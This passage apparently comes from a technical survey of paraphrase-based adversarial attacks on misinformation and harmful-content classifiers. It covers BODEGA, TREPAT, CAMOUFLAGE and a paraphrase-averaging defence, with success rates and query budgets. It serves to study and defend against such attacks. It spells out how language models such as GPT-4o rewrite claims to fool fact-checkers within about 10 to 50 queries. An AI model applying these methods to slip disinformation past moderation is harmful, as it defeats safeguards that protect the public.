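The method has no optimality guarantee because it doesn't minimise a cost or explore a transformation graph. A paraphrase that changes nine words can score as high as one that changes a single word. The beam search inside the paraphraser ranks texts by how likely the model is to write them, not by the cost of the edits. A tester could pick the successful candidate with the fewest changes, but that would only be the smallest change among 48 texts.

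Using a trained paraphraser also gives up completeness. T5 has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, and a paraphrase could be up to 48 tokens long, which allows about 10^216 sequences. If the 48 sequences tried all fail, another could still succeed. In the film-review test, the beam search succeeded on 93.9% of texts under the same checks, so at least 8.4% of the reviews had an adversarial example that the paraphraser missed.

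Without the final filter, the validity guarantee would disappear as well. Training makes failures rarer, and the average reward puts an upper bound on their share. A failed check earns 0 and the maximum reward is 10, so an average of 9 means at most 10% of the scored paraphrases failed. But the average doesn't show which ones failed, and the share could be higher on new texts.

The drift penalty is even weaker evidence that a rewrite preserves meaning, because the original paraphraser also makes mistakes. In one printed example, it changed a cut of at most ten jobs into a cut that would leave the company with ten jobs.

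### Paraphrasing on the BODEGA benchmark

To compare attacks on misinformation classifiers, Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, created a benchmark called BODEGA. It has four tasks: detecting hyperpartisan news articles, propaganda in single sentences, false claims presented with evidence, and rumours in Twitter threads. The score for each text is

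success × meaning × character similarity

Success is 1 if the label changes and 0 if it doesn't. The meaning score comes from BLEURT, a model trained to rate how closely two sentences agree. Character similarity is 1 minus the edit distance divided by the length of the longer text.

This product penalises even good paraphrases. A rewrite with a meaning score of 0.9 and a character similarity of 0.4 gets 0.36, while a one-word swap with scores of 0.6 and 0.97 gets 0.58. The separate scores are therefore more informative than their product.

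Przybyła and colleagues tested an older paraphraser, SCPN, alongside seven attacks that edit words or characters. SCPN produces about a dozen rewrites without using the classifier's scores. The table compares it with BERT-ATTACK, which replaces words using BERT's suggestions. The figures are averages over four classifiers, with no limit on queries.

| Task | SCPN: success | Meaning | Queries | BERT-ATTACK: success | Meaning | Queries |
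|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 82% | 0.09 | 12 | 90% | 0.63 | 910 |
| Propaganda | 54% | 0.38 | 12 | 72% | 0.69 | 76 |
| Fact-checking | 66% | 0.30 | 12 | 83% | 0.72 | 153 |
| Rumours | 41% | 0.17 | 11 | 62% | 0.42 | 860 |

SCPN changed most labels on two of the long or evidence-based tasks with very few queries, but its scores for preserving meaning are so low that many of its rewrites hardly count as paraphrases.

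### Language models with 50 queries

Language models write much better paraphrases. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* describes TREPAT, which splits a text into short passages and has a language model rewrite each one. The main tests used OLMo, an open 7-billion-parameter model. The limit was 50 queries per text, because estimates of how many posts social networks accept from one user range from 10 to 100 a day.

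TREPAT has two versions. The simple one uses each rewritten passage as it stands. The full one breaks the rewriting into separate changes, such as replacing "is resulting in" with "has caused", and combines them by beam search, guided by the classifier's probabilities. The table shows the success rate, meaning score and average number of queries for attacks on BERT.

| Task | BERT-ATTACK | BeamAttack | TREPAT, simple | TREPAT, full |
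|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 34.6%, 0.72, 40 | 24.0%, 0.78, 46 | 56.3%, 0.54, 26 | 38.7%, 0.71, 28 |
| Fact-checking | 30.9%, 0.76, 47 | 10.1%, 0.90, 49 | 64.4%, 0.73, 25 | 44.4%, 0.82, 34 |
| Rumours | 5.3%, 0.53, 49 | 3.6%, 0.88, 50 | 17.1%, 0.69, 45 | 14.2%, 0.87, 45 |
| News articles | 0%, –, 50 | 0%, –, 50 | 30.0%, 0.90, 38 | 18.5%, 0.94, 44 |

The simple version had the highest success rate on every task, but its lead on news articles depends heavily on the query limit. The articles average 709 words, so BERT-ATTACK runs out of queries while it is still ranking the words. A variant that takes the words in random order succeeded on 11.0% of articles. In another test with different limits, BeamAttack's advantage appeared only at 250 queries.

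The meaning scores for news articles are high partly because BODEGA averages over sentences, and most sentences in a long article stay the same.

The paper says the full version "guarantees better semantic similarity" than the simple one. The full version did have a higher average meaning score in all 16 combinations of task and classifier, but these results don't prove that it always will. TREPAT sets no minimum meaning score for a text. Its validity guarantee covers only its limits on the size and type of each change.

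Breaking up a rewrite into separate changes could, however, make exact search possible again. One rewrite typically yields about five changes, which gives 31 combinations. A program could test all of them within the 50-query limit and either find the smallest combination that flips the label or prove that none does. The proof would cover only the changes in that rewrite. TREPAT pools changes from many rewrites and searches them with a beam of five, so it has no such guarantee.

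### How far to trust the meaning scores

Two linguists compared TREPAT's successful examples with those of the best competing attack for each task and classifier. When they had a preference, they judged TREPAT better at preserving meaning in 64% to 75% of cases, depending on the task. For example, BERT-ATTACK changed a film's year from 1986 to 1987, while TREPAT wrote the clumsy but accurate "american 1986 american movie". But on fact-checking texts, they found the competing attacks' language more natural in 60% of cases.

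These are relative judgements. A text can preserve the meaning better than its rival and still change it.

Automatic meaning scores can be badly misleading here. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) describes an entry in a shared task that used BODEGA's scoring and asked teams to fool three classifiers. Fazla and colleagues report that, against the adversarially trained classifier, OpenFact succeeded on 71% to 100% of texts, depending on the dataset, with meaning scores of 0.75 to 0.86. Their own beam search succeeded on 87% to 100%, with scores of 0.55 to 0.84. The 0.84 was for fact-checking, yet that setting supplied nearly all of the human-rated sample in which only 7% of the edits preserved the meaning.

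TREPAT's score of 0.82 on fact-checking is therefore weak evidence that its rewrites are valid. The linguists' preferences are better evidence that the rewrites improve on word replacement.

Guo and colleagues added a different proxy to their 2026 evaluation of word-level attacks. They had GPT-4o label the edited texts and measured how often it chose the correct label. This measure is closer to what a tester needs than a similarity score is, but GPT-4o can make the same mistakes as the target classifier.

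### Rewriting claims for fact-checkers

Some fact-checking systems retrieve evidence from the web before they judge a claim. *CAMOUFLAGE* (Bethany, Vishwamitra and colleagues, 2025) attacked such systems using only their true-or-false verdicts and at most 10 queries per claim. GPT-4o rewrote each claim, and if the rewrite failed, a second GPT-4o agent revised the instructions for the next attempt.

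The program accepted a rewrite only if it passed two similarity thresholds and two checks by a smaller language model, one for meaning and one for coherence. Three people judged 200 pairs of original and rewritten claims, and Bethany and colleagues then set the thresholds strictly enough that the thresholds and checks together accepted none of the rewrites those people had rejected. This is a careful way to choose a filter, but it doesn't show how well the filter works on other claims, because the thresholds were fitted to the same 200 pairs.

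On two fact-checkers from academic research, the attack succeeded on 40.3% and 30.4% of claims. The best of four word- and character-level attacks succeeded on 2.2% and 3.9% under the same checks. Those four attacks need probabilities, which the fact-checkers don't provide, so Bethany and colleagues ran them on a substitute classifier and tested the results on the real targets. The gap therefore reflects their poorer information about the targets as well as their narrower edits. Current language models are well ahead of GPT-4o and OLMo and can probably find more successful rewrites.

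### Rewriting as a defence

A defender can use paraphrases too. In the method of Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, a language model writes N paraphrases of each incoming post, and the system averages the detector's scores over all N + 1 versions. An attacker's carefully chosen wording then affects only one of the scores directly. Chai and colleagues derive a lower bound on the probability of a correct decision:

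1 − σ² / ((N + 1) × δ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the detector's score across texts with the same meaning, and δ is the distance between the average score and the decision threshold. If σ and δ are both 0.2, the bound for nine paraphrases is 90%.

The formula treats the scores as independent, but paraphrases of one post share its topic and often many of its words. If every pair of scores had a correlation of 0.5, the bound in this example would fall to 45%. The derivation also assumes that the paraphrases keep the meaning and that the detector's average score for that meaning is on the correct side of the threshold. Finally, it assumes that the attacker's text is a typical sample, but the attacker chose that text because the detector misclassifies it. The bound is therefore not a certificate for any particular post.
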